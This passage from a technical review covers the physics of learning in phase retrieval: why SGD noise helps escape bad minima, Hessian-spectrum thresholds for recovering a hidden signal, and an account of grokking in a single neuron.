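where ζ(0) is the Gaussian output that a new example would give and λ* is a constant that depends on α and T. The eigenvector has in effect been trained on the examples, and most strongly on those with a large T(y). Later outputs carry an extra response term that records this dependence. Setting the term to zero gives back the equations for an artificial start. If gradient descent settles in a region where the loss is convex, the extra responses die away.

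The proof requires a loss with bounded derivatives, which excludes the plain quartic loss. Chen and Shen instead use a version that ignores examples with very large outputs or labels. They show that when α is large enough, a spectral start has an overlap of at least 0.98 with the signal, and gradient descent then converges to the signal exponentially fast. They do not say how large α must be, so the result does not settle what happens at α = 2 or 3.

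### Closer is not always better

To see how rough the loss is at α = 2, Mignacco and colleagues fixed one data set with d = 1,000 and ran full-batch gradient descent on it 50 times from each of three overlaps, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. Runs from the same overlap differed only in the random part z. By about t = 10, every run from 0.8 had recovered the signal exactly. Some of the runs that started lower also reached 0.8, but then got stuck there or nearby for a long time. Some runs from 0.65 were still stuck at t = 10, when some from 0.5 had already recovered the signal.

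The overlap fixes only one of the d coordinates of the weights. In a fresh start at 0.8, the other coordinates are random, and the training loss per example equals the test loss, which is 1 − m² = 0.36. A run that has climbed to 0.8 has adjusted its other coordinates to the training set. It can have a lower training loss and still be in a worse position to reach the solution, because small steps may be unable to reduce its remaining error. The two cases also differ in DMFT, because m(t) does not obey an equation of its own and its future depends on the whole history through the memory kernel. A closer start therefore helps on average, but distance to the solution poorly predicts whether a single run will succeed.

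Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, measured that average tendency with at least 1,000 runs for each combination of α and m₀, at d = 512. They divided the loss of each example by 0.01 + h₀² to keep a few very large labels from dominating. The α at which about half of the runs succeeded fell rapidly as m₀ rose. Failed runs generally ended with a larger overlap than they started with, so they had moved closer to the signal before stopping at a minimum.

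The procedure Maillard and colleagues used is also relevant to the difference between fresh and adapted weights. They held each run's overlap at m₀ for 60,000 steps while the other coordinates descended, then released it. Recovery needs considerably more data with this waiting period. Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota had introduced it in 2025 to suppress a finite-size effect that matters for random starts, and Maillard and colleagues extended it to informed starts. For informed starts, the waiting period also means that the weights have fitted the training set before the overlap can grow. Maillard and colleagues write that it is an open problem which starting points lead to which minimum.

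Mignacco and colleagues found that DMFT agreed well with the average overlap in 1,000 runs, each with its own data set, for all three starting values. In the infinite-dimensional theory, every run from a given m₀ follows the same curve, so the difference between lucky and unlucky runs from the same m₀ is a finite-size effect, and the theory describes only their average.

### Gradient descent against two kinds of SGD

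The main comparison used α = 3, m₀ = 0.2, d = 1,000 and steps of size 0.01. Mignacco and colleagues trained with the full batch, with ordinary SGD at b = 0.5, and with persistent SGD at b = 0.5 and persistence time τ = 1, where examples stay in or out of the batch for a while. They divided the gradient by b, so that smaller batches did not slow training down as they had in the classifier study. Each algorithm had 500 runs, with new data every time. By t = 1,000 the training loss was below 10⁻⁷ in

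- 9% of runs with gradient descent
- 30% with ordinary SGD
- 99% with persistent SGD

With 500 runs each, sampling error is at most about two percentage points, so chance cannot explain the differences.

Single runs of gradient descent show long plateaus in the overlap, interrupted by sudden jumps. Persistent SGD does not stay in one place for long, and ordinary SGD falls between the two.

The 30% depends on the step size as much as on the algorithm. When Mignacco and colleagues reduced the step from 0.01 to 0.0001, the curves of ordinary SGD converged to those of gradient descent, whereas persistent SGD converged to a different limit. Ordinary SGD at these settings is the same as persistent SGD with τ = 0.02, so the persistent version keeps examples in the batch 50 times longer. If we treat the noise in both as white, persistent SGD is also roughly 100 times noisier. This estimate is crude,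 because the batch changes too slowly for its noise to count as white, but it suggests that ordinary SGD may have done worse because it had too little noise. The comparison cannot separate that effect from a benefit of persistence itself.

These simulations are not compared with DMFT predictions, because solving the equations up to t = 1,000 would take too much computation. Mignacco and colleagues checked the theory for persistent SGD from a much better start, m₀ = 0.7, with b = 0.6 and τ = 2. The predicted average overlap and loss agreed well with 500 simulated runs.

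The ranking did not depend on the spherical constraint. Noise also helped when a ridge penalty replaced the constraint, or when nothing limited the length of the weights. Ordinary SGD did better with a penalty of λ = 1, and persistent SGD did better with a small one. With little or no penalty, the test error fell, rose and fell again during training.

### How much noise is best

At τ = 1, Mignacco and colleagues varied b from 0.01 to 1 and found the best median overlap at intermediate values. The best batch is therefore a sizeable fraction of the data set, whereas they cite evidence favouring small batches in deep networks trained on real data. The longest persistence did not give the best results either.

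The runs at b = 0.5 used values of τ from 0.05 to 5. Until about t = τ the batch hardly changes, so the run is gradient descent on half the data, or 1.5 examples per dimension, and it soon stalls. Once the batch has changed, the overlap rises suddenly, because a point where the gradient on one half of the data is zero generally has a nonzero gradient on another half. A long persistence time delays this rise and therefore the recovery of the signal. If τ is very short, the gradients of successive batches average out before the weights have moved far, and the plateaus and jumps of gradient descent reappear near the signal.

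### Thermal noise has to be cooled

The Langevin algorithm uses the full batch and adds Gaussian white noise to each weight, with a variance of 2T per unit of time, where T is the temperature. In the DMFT equations, this adds 2Tδ(t − t') to the covariance of the noise ξ and a constant T to the multiplier that keeps the weights on the sphere. Theory and simulation also agreed for this algorithm, at T = 1 and m₀ = 0.7.

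Langevin runs started from m₀ = 0.2 also did best at an intermediate temperature. Mignacco and colleagues switched the temperature to zero at t = 700, because the weights never come to rest at a constant nonzero temperature. At α = 3, a temperature of 0.1 would hold the overlap at about 0.98 instead of 1, assuming small fluctuations around the solution.

Mini-batch noise needs no such switch, because of the self-annealing already seen in the classifier. The pull of an example is proportional to

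ℓ' = h(h² − h₀²)

which is zero for every example once w = w*. At a bad minimum the total force is also zero, but only because the pulls of different examples cancel. Removing half of the examples breaks the cancellation and pushes the weights away. The noise is therefore absent at the solution and present in the traps, whereas thermal noise is equally strong in both.

In practice, this leaves two numbers to tune, b and τ, instead of a whole cooling schedule. The only cooling tested was a sudden stop, so the experiment does not show that thermal noise would perform worse than SGD under a good schedule.

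The difference between the two kinds of noise also matters more in some problems than in others. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent-like relaxation is equivalent to Metropolis dynamics in discrete optimization*, Angelini, Cavaliere and colleagues (2023) studied problems with discrete variables. They found that an SGD-like algorithm behaved very much like Metropolis dynamics, a standard way of simulating a system at a fixed temperature. The matching temperature depended on the batch size. The match also held out of equilibrium, and they used it to choose efficient batch sizes for recovering a hidden signal.

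### A test in the infinite-dimensional limit

The simulations at d = 1,000 left open whether the advantage of SGD survives in larger systems. Kamali and Urbani (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent outperforms Gradient Descent in recovering a high-dimensional signal*, answered this for a related problem that is easier to solve. Each label is a random quadratic function of the hidden vector,

y_μ = (1/d) Σ_{i<j} J^μ_ij w*_i w*_j

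with independent standard Gaussian numbers J^μ_ij, and the loss is half the squared error. The model also has two perfect solutions, w* and −w*, among exponentially many bad minima.

For fixed weights, the output is linear in the random numbers J, and the squared loss makes the force linear in the output. DMFT then yields equations for m, C and R in which only the switches that put an example into the batch have to be sampled. This avoids simulating a nonlinear effective process, which phase retrieval requires, so the equations can be solved to much longer times.

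Kamali and Urbani used ordinary SGD with a step size of 0.1, a gradient divided by b, and a starting overlap of 0.0001. They measured how long the squared distance to the signal, |w − w*|²/d, took to fall below 0.15. This time increased as α decreased, and they fitted it with a power law that diverges at a threshold α*.

| Fraction of examples in the batch, b | Fitted threshold α* |
|---|---|
| 1 (gradient descent) | 2.28 |
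| 0.2 | 2.26 |
| 0.1 | 1.84 |

At α = 2.28, where the fitted time for gradient descent diverges, SGD with b = 0.1 still found the signal in a finite time. This is stronger evidence than the earlier percentages because it comes from equations for infinite dimension. However, the thresholds are extrapolations. Almost all of the shift appears between b = 0.2 and b = 0.1, since at b = 0.2 SGD was faster than gradient descent but needed almost as much data. The result was also obtained with only one step size, and the noise of ordinary SGD vanishes as the step size shrinks.

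Close to the threshold, recovery happens in two stages. The weights first settle into a state with little or no overlap with the signal, and much later that state becomes unstable. Under gradient descent, the first stage shows ageing, meaning that the weights move more and more slowly. Under SGD, noise keeps the weights moving at a steady rate, and their statistics stop depending on how long training has lasted. A theory of the SGD threshold would have to explain when this steady state becomes unstable. Kamali and Urbani left that to later work.

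Both studies concern losses with one or two perfect solutions among many bad minima. Overparametrised neural networks, which have far more weights than they need to fit their data, have connected regions of zero training loss by contrast. Mignacco and colleagues and Kamali and Urbani point out this difference, but neither study tests whether noise gives a similar advantage in such networks.

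## Phase retrieval from a random start

An informed start skips the hardest part of phase retrieval, which is reaching a nonzero overlap with the signal. From a random start, the DMFT equations keep the overlap at zero at every finite time, so they alone cannot distinguish the values of α where gradient descent eventually succeeds from those where it fails. The known results come from analyzing the curvature of the loss. They give the α above which gradient descent leaves the region of zero overlap, and they explain why simulations succeed with fewer examples than that.

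### A plateau, then a second descent

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues ran gradient descent on the sphere with the quartic loss in 16,384 dimensions. The training loss fell quickly and then levelled off. At α = 6 it never reached zero. At α = 12 it stayed near the plateau for a long time, after which only some runs recovered the signal. At α = 18 and 24 the runs soon left the plateau and recovered the signal.

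They measured the height of the plateau by training on shuffled labels, which leave no hidden vector to find. The loss settled at a value they call the threshold energy, and runs with true labels approached the same value before escaping. The comparison relies on the sign symmetry of the problem. In most learning tasks, even a crude linear fit beats chance, so true and shuffled labels would give different loss curves from the start.

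*Supplementary Material of Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues, 2020) compares a run with true labels to one with shuffled labels. Both runs used the same inputs and starting weights, with d = 2,048 and α = 10. For about 900 steps, their Hessians had nearly the same eigenvalues. Around step 1,210, the run with true labels crossed the threshold energy, and one eigenvalue dropped below all the others. By step 1,510, this run had found the signal. In the run with shuffled labels, the two lowest eigenvalues stayed close together, and the loss kept slowly approaching the plateau.

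As α increased, the final overlaps first split into a low group and a group near one. At larger α, almost all runs ended near one. Training and test loss fall together in the second descent, unlike in late generalisation, where the test loss falls after a neuron has fitted its training data.

### Barely stable minima

The explanation came from the spiked matrix-tensor model, in which a noisy matrix and a noisy array hide the same vector. Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?*, wrote the Hessian at a stationary point with zero overlap, up to a positive factor, as

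W + t I − θ e eᵀ

Here W is a random symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues fill the band from −2 to 2, e is the unit vector along the signal, and θ measures the signal's strength. The number t falls as the loss at the stationary point rises.

If we ignore the signal term, the stationary point is a minimum when t is above 2. At t = 2 the band touches zero, and at higher losses the stationary points are saddles with many downward directions. The minima at t = 2, called threshold states, are therefore barely stable. They are also the most numerous and least curved minima, so training from a random start is likely to reach them first.

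The signal term has no effect on the band as long as θ is at most 1. Above that, one eigenvalue separates from the band and sits at t − θ − 1/θ, and its eigenvector has an overlap with the signal. This is the BBP transition, named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. For threshold states the separated eigenvalue is

2 − θ − 1/θ = −(θ − 1)²/θ

which is negative as soon as it exists. A deeper minimum has t above 2, so its separated eigenvalue starts out positive and the minimum survives to larger θ. Descent can thus escape from the threshold states while exponentially many deeper minima remain. It never visits them.

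For a matrix with noise variance Δ₂ and a third-order array with noise variance 1, θ reaches 1 at 1/Δ₂ = 2. Numerical solutions of the DMFT equations agree with this, since the loss stayed at the threshold energy for 1/Δ₂ = 1.5 and 1.9 but left it for 2.3 and 2.7.

DMFT also gives the threshold without counting minima. In this model the equations close in m, C and R, and at zero overlap they have the slow, ageing solution known from spin glasses. The 2019 study added a tiny overlap to that solution and found that the overlap grows if θ is above 1 and shrinks otherwise. Neither derivation is rigorous, so the threshold was left as a conjecture, but two very different calculations gave the same formula.

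Phase retrieval has no such double check. Urbani warns that counting minima cannot determine where an algorithm ends up, because it is hard to justify which minima matter for it. The assumption that gradient descent reaches barely stable states in phase retrieval comes from spin glasses, and the main evidence for it is the runs with shuffled labels.

### The condition for a separate eigenvalue

For weights on the sphere, the Hessian in phase retrieval is

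H = (1/d) Σ_μ ℓ''(h_μ) x_μ x_μᵀ − α⟨hℓ'⟩ I

The last term shifts all eigenvalues equally. For the loss ¼(h² − h₀²)² the curvature of an example is

ℓ'' = 3h² − h₀²

It is negative when the label is large and the output is small. Inputs with large labels have large components along ±w*, so these examples contribute negative curvature to the loss mainly along the signal direction.

At a random start, h and h₀ are independent, so the expected Hessian is −2α along w* and zero in every other direction perpendicular to w. This matches the growth rate 2α of a small overlap when training uses fresh examples. With a fixed data set, randomness spreads the zero eigenvalues into a band. The typical width of the band grows as √α and the signal's eigenvalue grows as α, so the signal's eigenvalue should separate from the band when there are enough data.

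Random matrix theory makes this precise. Let s be the average of 1/(λ − λ₋) over the eigenvalues λ, where λ₋ is the lower edge of the band, and define for each example

g = sℓ''/(1 + sℓ'')

The transition happens when two conditions hold together:

- α⟨g²⟩ = 1, which locates the edge of the band
- α⟨g(1 − h₀²)⟩ = 1, which puts the signal's eigenvalue exactly at that edge

If every ℓ'' equals 1, the first condition gives the lower edge of the Marchenko-Pastur law from linear regression. (Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota, whose work comes below, print the edge condition with other powers in two places. The form above follows from their derivation and agrees with that of Sarao Mannelli and colleagues.)

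At threshold states a third condition applies, because the lowest eigenvalue of the band has to be zero once the shift is included:

α⟨hℓ'⟩ = −1/s + α⟨ℓ''/(1 + sℓ'')⟩

All these averages are over the joint distribution of h and h₀ on the training set. This distribution is a product of two Gaussians at a random start, but training has changed it in a threshold state, where no exact formula for it is known.

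### The replica estimate of 13.8

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues approximated the missing distribution with the replica method, treating the loss as an energy at zero temperature. They assumed that the copies of the weights form clusters, with one overlap inside a cluster and a smaller one between clusters. This assumption is called one-step replica symmetry breaking. They selected the threshold states by setting the cluster parameter so that the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero, whereas the usual calculation adjusts the parameter to find the lowest loss.

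The approximation did reasonably well where they could test it. The predicted height of the plateau was close to the average over 1,000 shuffled-label runs with d = 2,048, and so were the first four moments of the output distribution. Inserting the distribution into the conditions above gave a threshold of

α_c ≈ 13.8

Earlier proofs for gradient descent from a random start needed n to grow as d times a power of log d. The finite threshold α_c suggests that the logarithmic factor is unnecessary.

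The number itself did not match simulations, in which most runs recovered the signal before α reached about 7. The simulations used from 500 runs at d = 8,192 to 125,000 at d = 32, so sampling error does not explain the gap. The step size had some influence, since the success curve at d = 1,024 kept shifting as the step shrank from 0.006 to 0.0002. The 2020 paper did not explain the gap or establish whether it would persist in larger systems.

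### A loss with bounded curvature

Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024), in *From Zero to Hero*, followed the Hessian through the whole descent, starting with the random initial weights. For that they had to change the loss. Up to a constant factor, theirs is

ℓ_a = ¼ (h² − h₀²)²/(a + h₀²)

with a = 1 in most of the work.

The quartic loss is a problem because 3h² − h₀² has no lower bound. The labels are squares of Gaussian numbers, so the largest grows with the size of the data set, from about 15 among 10,000 examples to about 24 among a million. If the output on such an example is near zero, that example alone lowers an eigenvalue by roughly the size of its label, in the direction of its input. As d goes to infinity, the lowest eigenvalues at a random start therefore come from single extreme examples, whose inputs have a vanishing overlap with w*. The band has no sharp lower edge for the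 signal to separate from. The formula for g also fails, since it requires 1 + sℓ'' to be positive for every example.

Under the normalised loss the curvature is

ℓ'' = (3h² − h₀²)/(a + h₀²)

which is always above −1. No single example can dominate, and the band ends at a definite point. For the shape of the band, Bonnaire and colleagues treat the curvatures as if they were independent of the inputs. They treat the signal direction separately, because there the dependence matters. At d = 4,096 the predicted band and separate eigenvalue matched those of simulated Hessians closely.

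### A useful direction that descent loses

For a = 1, the conditions give a threshold of 1.13 at a random start. Above this threshold, almost every random starting point has a direction of negative curvature with a definite overlap with the signal.

Bonnaire and colleagues also needed the distribution of h and h₀ for the threshold states. They measured it in simulations at d = 512, 1,024 and 2,048, extrapolated to infinite dimension and obtained a threshold of 6.55. A calculation with one step of replica symmetry breaking gave 6.9. They expect further steps to close the gap and use 6.55. The same numerical procedure, applied at the start of training, reproduced the exact value of 1.13.

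This splits the infinite-dimensional problem into three ranges of α:

- Below 1.13, neither the start nor the threshold states have a direction that points to the signal.
- Between 1.13 and 6.55, the start has one and the threshold states do not.
- Above 6.55, both have one, so descent first stalls and then finds the signal.

In the middle range of α, the curvature is informative at first, but gradient descent destroys this information. At α ≈ 5.05, the signal's eigenvalue rejoins the band at about t = 3, in that study's units. It rejoins sooner for smaller α.

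The formula for ℓ'' suggests why. The examples that bend the loss downwards have large labels and small outputs. Gradient descent increases the size of those outputs, and it can do so through the random parts of the inputs, even while the weights have zero overlap with w*. Once an example is fitted, h² equals h₀² and its curvature is 2h₀²/(a + h₀²). This is positive, and largest for the examples with the largest labels, whose inputs are the most aligned with the signal. Fitting the training set at zero overlap therefore removes the downward curvature that pointed to w*.

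### Why finite systems succeed earlier

In infinite dimension the overlap starts at exactly zero, so it cannot grow even if there is a useful direction at the start. In a finite system the overlap starts at about 1/√d and grows exponentially while the useful direction lasts, at a rate c that depends on the curvature. The escape time is therefore about (ln d)/(2c).

For d = 1,000 the overlap starts near 0.03 and the escape takes 3.5/c. For d = 1,000,000 it starts near 0.001 and the escape takes 6.9/c. A system a thousand times larger needs only twice as long, and doubling the time again would require d = 10¹². (The same logarithm enters the sample counts of one-pass training.)

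In the middle range, success therefore requires the overlap to become sizeable before the useful direction disappears. The direction disappears after a time that does not depend on d. As d goes to infinity, the overlap always fails to become sizeable in time, but the approach to this limit is so slow that we can infer little from it about systems of practical size.

One run at d = 2,048 succeeded with α = 3.1, less than half the infinite-dimensional threshold. The loss dropped to a plateau and stayed there for most of the run, while the overlap grew to about 0.4 in absolute value. At that overlap the plateau no longer trapped the weights, because the Hessian still had one negative eigenvalue. The weights moved along its eigenvector and reached −w*, which is as good a solution as w*.

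If this account is right, the α needed for a given success rate should rise with log d. Bonnaire and colleagues found such a rise between d = 256 and d = 8,192. This supports the account, but only over a narrow range, since ln d increases from 5.5 to 9.0. They also think the mechanism explains the gap between 13.8 and 7 in the 2020 study. That is plausible, but they ran their tests with the normalised loss, and the replica value of 13.8 has its own error.

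### Starts with less overlap, and with more

To remove the finite-size advantage, Bonnaire and colleagues repeated the 60,000-step waiting period from the informed-start experiments, but held the overlap at exactly zero. This constraint requires knowing the signal, so the procedure is useful for studying the loss but not for solving the problem. From these constrained starts, the success curves for different d cross at about α = 5.5. The curves for ordinary random starts lie at lower α and show no clear crossing.

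The crossing at 5.5 is still below 6.55. Reducing the step size tenfold raised it only to 5.65, and holding the weights for longer than 30,000 steps made no difference. Bonnaire and colleagues suspect further finite-size effects but do not resolve the discrepancy. The values 5.5 and 6.55 are also not fully independent, because the distribution used to derive 6.55 came from the same kind of constrained run.

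A spectral start picks out the useful direction before gradient descent can lose it. Bonnaire and colleagues computed the Hessian at a random point and started from the eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue. Gradient descent then recovered the signal for α above about 2.14. For α between 1.13 and 2.14, it ended with a partial overlap, so there are also bad minima with nonzero overlap.

The Hessian at a random point is not the best matrix for this purpose. The two BBP conditions show what the best one is. Since ⟨(1 − h₀²)²⟩ = 2, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality rules out any solution with α below 0.5, where no estimator beats a random guess anyway. At α = 0.5 the only solution is g = 1 − h₀², which means

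sℓ'' = 1/h₀² − 1

Spectral methods use the largest eigenvalue instead of the lowest, so the sign flips, giving 1 − 1/h₀², the optimal weighting of Luo, Alghamdi and Lu. This weighting depends only on the label, whereas the Hessian's weights also contain the output h, which is pure noise at a random point.

### Which numbers can be compared

None of these thresholds for phase retrieval comes from DMFT. In principle, the effective equation would give the distribution of h and h₀ at every moment, and the BBP conditions depend on that distribution. But threshold states lie at infinitely long times, which numerical solutions cannot reach. Researchers have therefore obtained the distribution from replica calculations or simulations, then used random matrix theory to calculate the threshold.

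| Loss | Event | α | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartic | Threshold states become unstable | 13.8 | Replicas and random matrices |
| Quartic | Most random starts succeed | about 7 | Simulation |
| Normalised, a = 1 | Random start has a useful direction | 1.13 | Random matrices |
| Normalised, a = 1 | Threshold states become unstable | 6.55 | Simulation and random matrices |
| Normalised, a = 1 | Threshold states become unstable | 6.9 | Replicas and random matrices |
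| Normalised, a = 1 | Constrained starts succeed | about 5.5 | Simulation |
| Normalised, a = 1 | Spectral starts succeed | about 2.14 | Simulation |
| Normalised, a = 0.1 | Random start has a useful direction | 2.16 | Random matrices |
| Normalised, a = 0.1 | Threshold states become unstable | 4.65 | Simulation and random matrices |
| Normalised, a = 0.1 | Constrained starts succeed | about 4.5 | Simulation |

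Only rows with the same loss can be compared. The values 6.55 and 13.8 are for different loss functions on the same data, so 6.55 is not a correction of 13.8. The curvature threshold of 1.13 at a = 1 matches the α at which approximate message passing achieves exact recovery, but only by coincidence. The curvature threshold rises to 2.16 when a is 0.1, while the message passing threshold depends on the algorithm and the data.

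The same change lowers the threshold for the threshold states from 6.55 to 4.65. A smaller a makes the start less informative but the traps easier to leave, and in simulations both random and constrained starts succeeded with fewer examples. The constrained runs also agree much better with the theory at a = 0.1, where they give 4.5 and the theory predicts 4.65. Bonnaire and colleagues suggest searching for losses that allow recovery with even fewer examples.

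## A single neuron whose test error falls late

Earlier work on phase retrieval took the joint distribution of h and h₀ on the training set from replicas or simulations. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, compute it from DMFT for gradient descent with discrete steps. They use the resulting threshold to explain grokking, a fall in test error that comes long after the training error has dropped. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022 in networks that learned modular arithmetic. Test accuracy stayed near chance until long after training accuracy was perfect. Montanari and Wang find a milder version in a single neuron.

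### Easy and hard directions

Suppose the labels depend on a few hidden directions. Montanari and Wang call a direction hard if the average projection of the inputs on it is zero even among examples that share the same label and the same projections on the other hidden directions. If only one direction is hidden, this means that the label carries no information about the sign of the projection. The remaining directions are easy. (The word "hard" does not have its meaning from computational complexity theory here.)

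With labels y = sign(h₀), the hidden direction w* is easy to find. Inputs with label +1 have a positive average projection on w*, so averaging the vectors y_μ x_μ gives a positive overlap at any α above zero. Phase retrieval is hard because the label h₀² is the same for h₀ and −h₀, so the projections on w* cancel in every average of the inputs weighted by a function of the label.

One task can contain both easy and hard directions. If the label is the sum of the outputs of two identical hidden neurons, swapping the neurons doesn't change the label, so the sum of their weight vectors is an easy direction and the difference is a hard one.

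In 2024, Dandi, Troiani and colleagues showed that a two-layer network can reach a nonzero overlap with the easy directions in a fixed number of gradient steps, however large the dimension. Montanari and Wang proved that the overlap with hard directions stays at zero for any fixed number of steps. In phase retrieval, as long as the weights have no overlap with w*, the output on an example depends only on its label and on parts of the input unrelated to h₀. The example's contribution to the update along w* is this output's error signal times h₀. Since h₀ is equally likely to be positive or negative for a given label, these contributions average to zero, and the overlap remains zero after the next step.

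The symmetry of the labels is enough for this argument. The model does not also have to treat w and −w alike, as it does with the quartic loss. Meanwhile, the weights adapt to the training examples through the random parts of the inputs, so a gap opens between training and test loss.

### The Hessian along the path

Whether the small chance overlap of a random start can grow along a hard direction depends on the curvature of the loss at the point that training has reached. For a neuron with output σ(h), the Hessian of the averaged loss is

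H = (1/n) Σ_μ G_μ x_μ x_μᵀ,  G = ℓ'' σ'(h)² + ℓ' σ''(h)

where the derivatives of ℓ are with respect to the neuron's output.

Montanari and Wang use the Huber loss, which is half the squared error for errors up to 1 and grows linearly beyond that. The activation is GeLU, σ(h) = hΦ(h), where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. It is smooth, and close to h for large positive h and to zero for large negative h. These choices keep G bounded, so no single example can dominate the lowest eigenvalues, as examples with extreme labels do under the quartic loss.

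If the label exceeds the output by more than 1, then ℓ'' = 0 and ℓ' = −1, which gives

G = −(2 − h²) φ(h)

with φ the standard Gaussian density. At h = 0 this is −0.80. As under the other phase retrieval losses, examples with large labels and small outputs therefore bend the loss downwards, mainly along ±w*, until the neuron fits them.

The main theorem determines the Hessian's spectrum after any fixed number of steps t, as n and d go to infinity. Most eigenvalues form a band. Above a threshold α_NN(t), at least one eigenvalue lies below both the band and zero, and its eigenvector overlaps with the hard directions. Below the threshold, none of the lowest eigenvectors does. For phase retrieval, the equation for the separate eigenvalue reduces to the second BBP condition for a random start, ⟨g(1 − h₀²)⟩ = 1/α, with G in place of the earlier curvature (up to normalisation). DMFT gives the distribution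 of G.

The proof is difficult because the weights at step t depend on the same inputs that appear in the Hessian. But t gradient steps use the data matrix only through a limited number of matrix-vector products. Once we fix the results of those products, the rest of the matrix is still Gaussian. The fixed part has low rank, so it cannot move the band but can push separate eigenvalues out of it. We can locate these eigenvalues by finding where the determinant of a matrix whose size does not grow with d is zero.

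For the GeLU neuron with step size 1.5, Montanari and Wang solved the DMFT equations for up to 25 steps, using 900,000 random samples per step. The threshold rose from 4.35 at the start to 5.85 after ten steps, and extrapolating to long times gave α_NN ≈ 6.05. Memorising the training set thus makes the curvature less informative here too, though the threshold rises much less than it did for the normalised loss, where Bonnaire and colleagues found an increase from 1.13 to 6.55.

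### One neuron against the best efficient method

Montanari and Wang tested the prediction with labels h₀² in 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 dimensions, running 60 trials for each dimension and value of α. Each trial ran for at most 1,000 steps and counted as a success if the cosine between w and ±w* reached 0.5. For every dimension tested, the success rate rose sharply from near zero to near one around α = 6.

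The match is closer than the earlier experiments on finite systems might suggest, where random starts succeeded well below the infinite-dimensional threshold. This is probably because the GeLU neuron has little chance to succeed early in training. Its useful direction exists at the start only above 4.35, and the threshold nearly reaches its final value within ten steps.

The best known efficient method, a spectral method, achieves weak recovery above α = 0.5, so training the neuron takes about twelve times as much data. When training started from the optimal spectral estimate instead of a random point, the observed threshold fell about fivefold, to roughly 1.2. Most of the data is therefore needed to find the direction, since training the same neuron with the same loss can preserve and improve a good estimate with far fewer examples.

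Gradient descent is wasteful at finding the direction because it acts as a poorly tuned spectral method. The threshold is the same as for a matrix of the form

Σ_μ Γ(y_μ, ζ_μ) x_μ x_μᵀ

where ζ_μ is noise independent of the example. The loss, the activation and the first steps of training determine the weighting Γ, and none of them is designed for detecting w*.

### The late fall in test loss

The main grokking run used d = 5,000 and α = 17.5, or 87,500 training examples. At first the training loss fell while the test loss stayed near its starting value and the overlap stayed close to zero. At around step 80 the overlap rose towards one, and the gap between the two losses closed. Both losses then levelled off near 0.6. They could not reach zero because a GeLU neuron outputs almost nothing when its input is strongly negative, whereas the target h₀² is large whether h₀ is strongly negative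 or strongly positive.

In this run, the neuron never fits its training set perfectly, unlike the networks that learned modular arithmetic. In both cases, though, the model improves early on the training data but not on new data, and learns the rule only late.

The account makes three predictions, which Montanari and Wang checked at d = 5,000 with a step size of 0.5:

- Grokking needs α above α_NN. At α = 5 the overlap stayed near zero throughout.
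- The delay grows as α approaches α_NN from above. The overlap rose at about step 100 for α = 15 and step 300 for α = 10.
- The gap shrinks when α is far above α_NN. At α = 50 the neuron learned quickly, and training and test loss hardly differed.

The delay is longer near the threshold because the separate eigenvalue has only just emerged. If the eigenvalue is −κ and the step size is η, the escape time estimated earlier is about (ln d)/(2ηκ) steps. The observed delays correspond to κ ≈ 0.09 at α = 15 and κ ≈ 0.03 at α = 10. By the same estimate, a tenfold increase in dimension would lengthen the delay at α = 10 only from 300 to about 380 steps.

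The gap shrinks at large α because more data leave less room for memorising. Grokking is therefore easiest to see at moderate α, where there are enough examples to learn the direction but few enough to memorise in part.

### The step from curvature to learning

The theorem on the Hessian is rigorous for any fixed number of steps. A second theorem covers the limit of long times, taken after the limit of large dimension, but it assumes that the outputs on the training examples settle to fixed values. This assumption is substantial because it excludes the ageing that Kamali and Urbani found under gradient descent in a closely related problem. One can test it numerically with the DMFT equations, but the value of 6.05 was extrapolated from 25 steps.

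The late fall in test loss happens at times of order log d, beyond the fixed times that DMFT covers. Montanari and Wang expect the Hessian they computed to govern the growth of the overlap until then. The simulations support this hypothesis, but Montanari and Wang list its proof as an open problem.

Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, proved part of such a picture for a different neuron. Their model and labels both use the square function, cut off at a large constant M. They showed that full-batch gradient descent recovers w* exactly when α is above a constant that depends on M, and that finding the direction takes on the order of log d steps.

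However, the weights in their proof start with length only d⁻¹⁵. The outputs are then negligible, so each early step multiplies the weights by the same matrix, built from the inputs and labels. The neuron finds the direction before it has memorised anything. The proof confirms that a number of examples proportional to d and about log d steps can suffice, but it does not test whether the Hessian after memorisation determines the outcome. Kovačević and colleagues also do not calculate the critical α, and suggest using DMFT to do so.

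### Other activations and widths

The threshold depends on the model as well as on the data. Montanari and Wang repeated the calculation for the activation

σ(h) = 9(1 − exp(−h²/9))

which is close to h² for small h and levels off at 9. This neuron can represent most of the target. Its threshold rose from about 2.0 at the start to 3.2 after ten steps, with an extrapolated limit of 3.6. The success rates in simulations again changed sharply near the predicted value.

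Late generalisation also appeared at α = 10 with this activation and at α = 17.5 with ReLU, which equals h for positive h and zero otherwise. The theorems do not cover ReLU because it has a kink at zero.

For networks with several neurons, the theory works only when the width is large but still much smaller than d. The Hessian's lowest eigenvalues then come almost entirely from separate blocks, one for each neuron, and the threshold for the network is the lowest threshold of any block. The correction is of order one over the width, so the result is of little use for networks with two to ten neurons.

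Those networks are the ones Montanari and Wang could simulate. With five GeLU neurons, the transition was near α = 3.5 instead of 6, counting a run as a success if at least one neuron found the direction. When the width grew with the dimension, from 4 neurons at d = 400 to 12 at d = 1,200, the transition moved slightly towards larger α. It is not known whether the threshold keeps falling as networks get wider.

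### From fixed to learned features

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) had explained grokking differently in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, using the same kind of quadratic target. A network trains lazily if its weights barely move, so that it behaves like a linear model built on its initial features. In rich training, the features change. Kumar and colleagues argue that a network groks when it first fits the data lazily and learns useful features only later.

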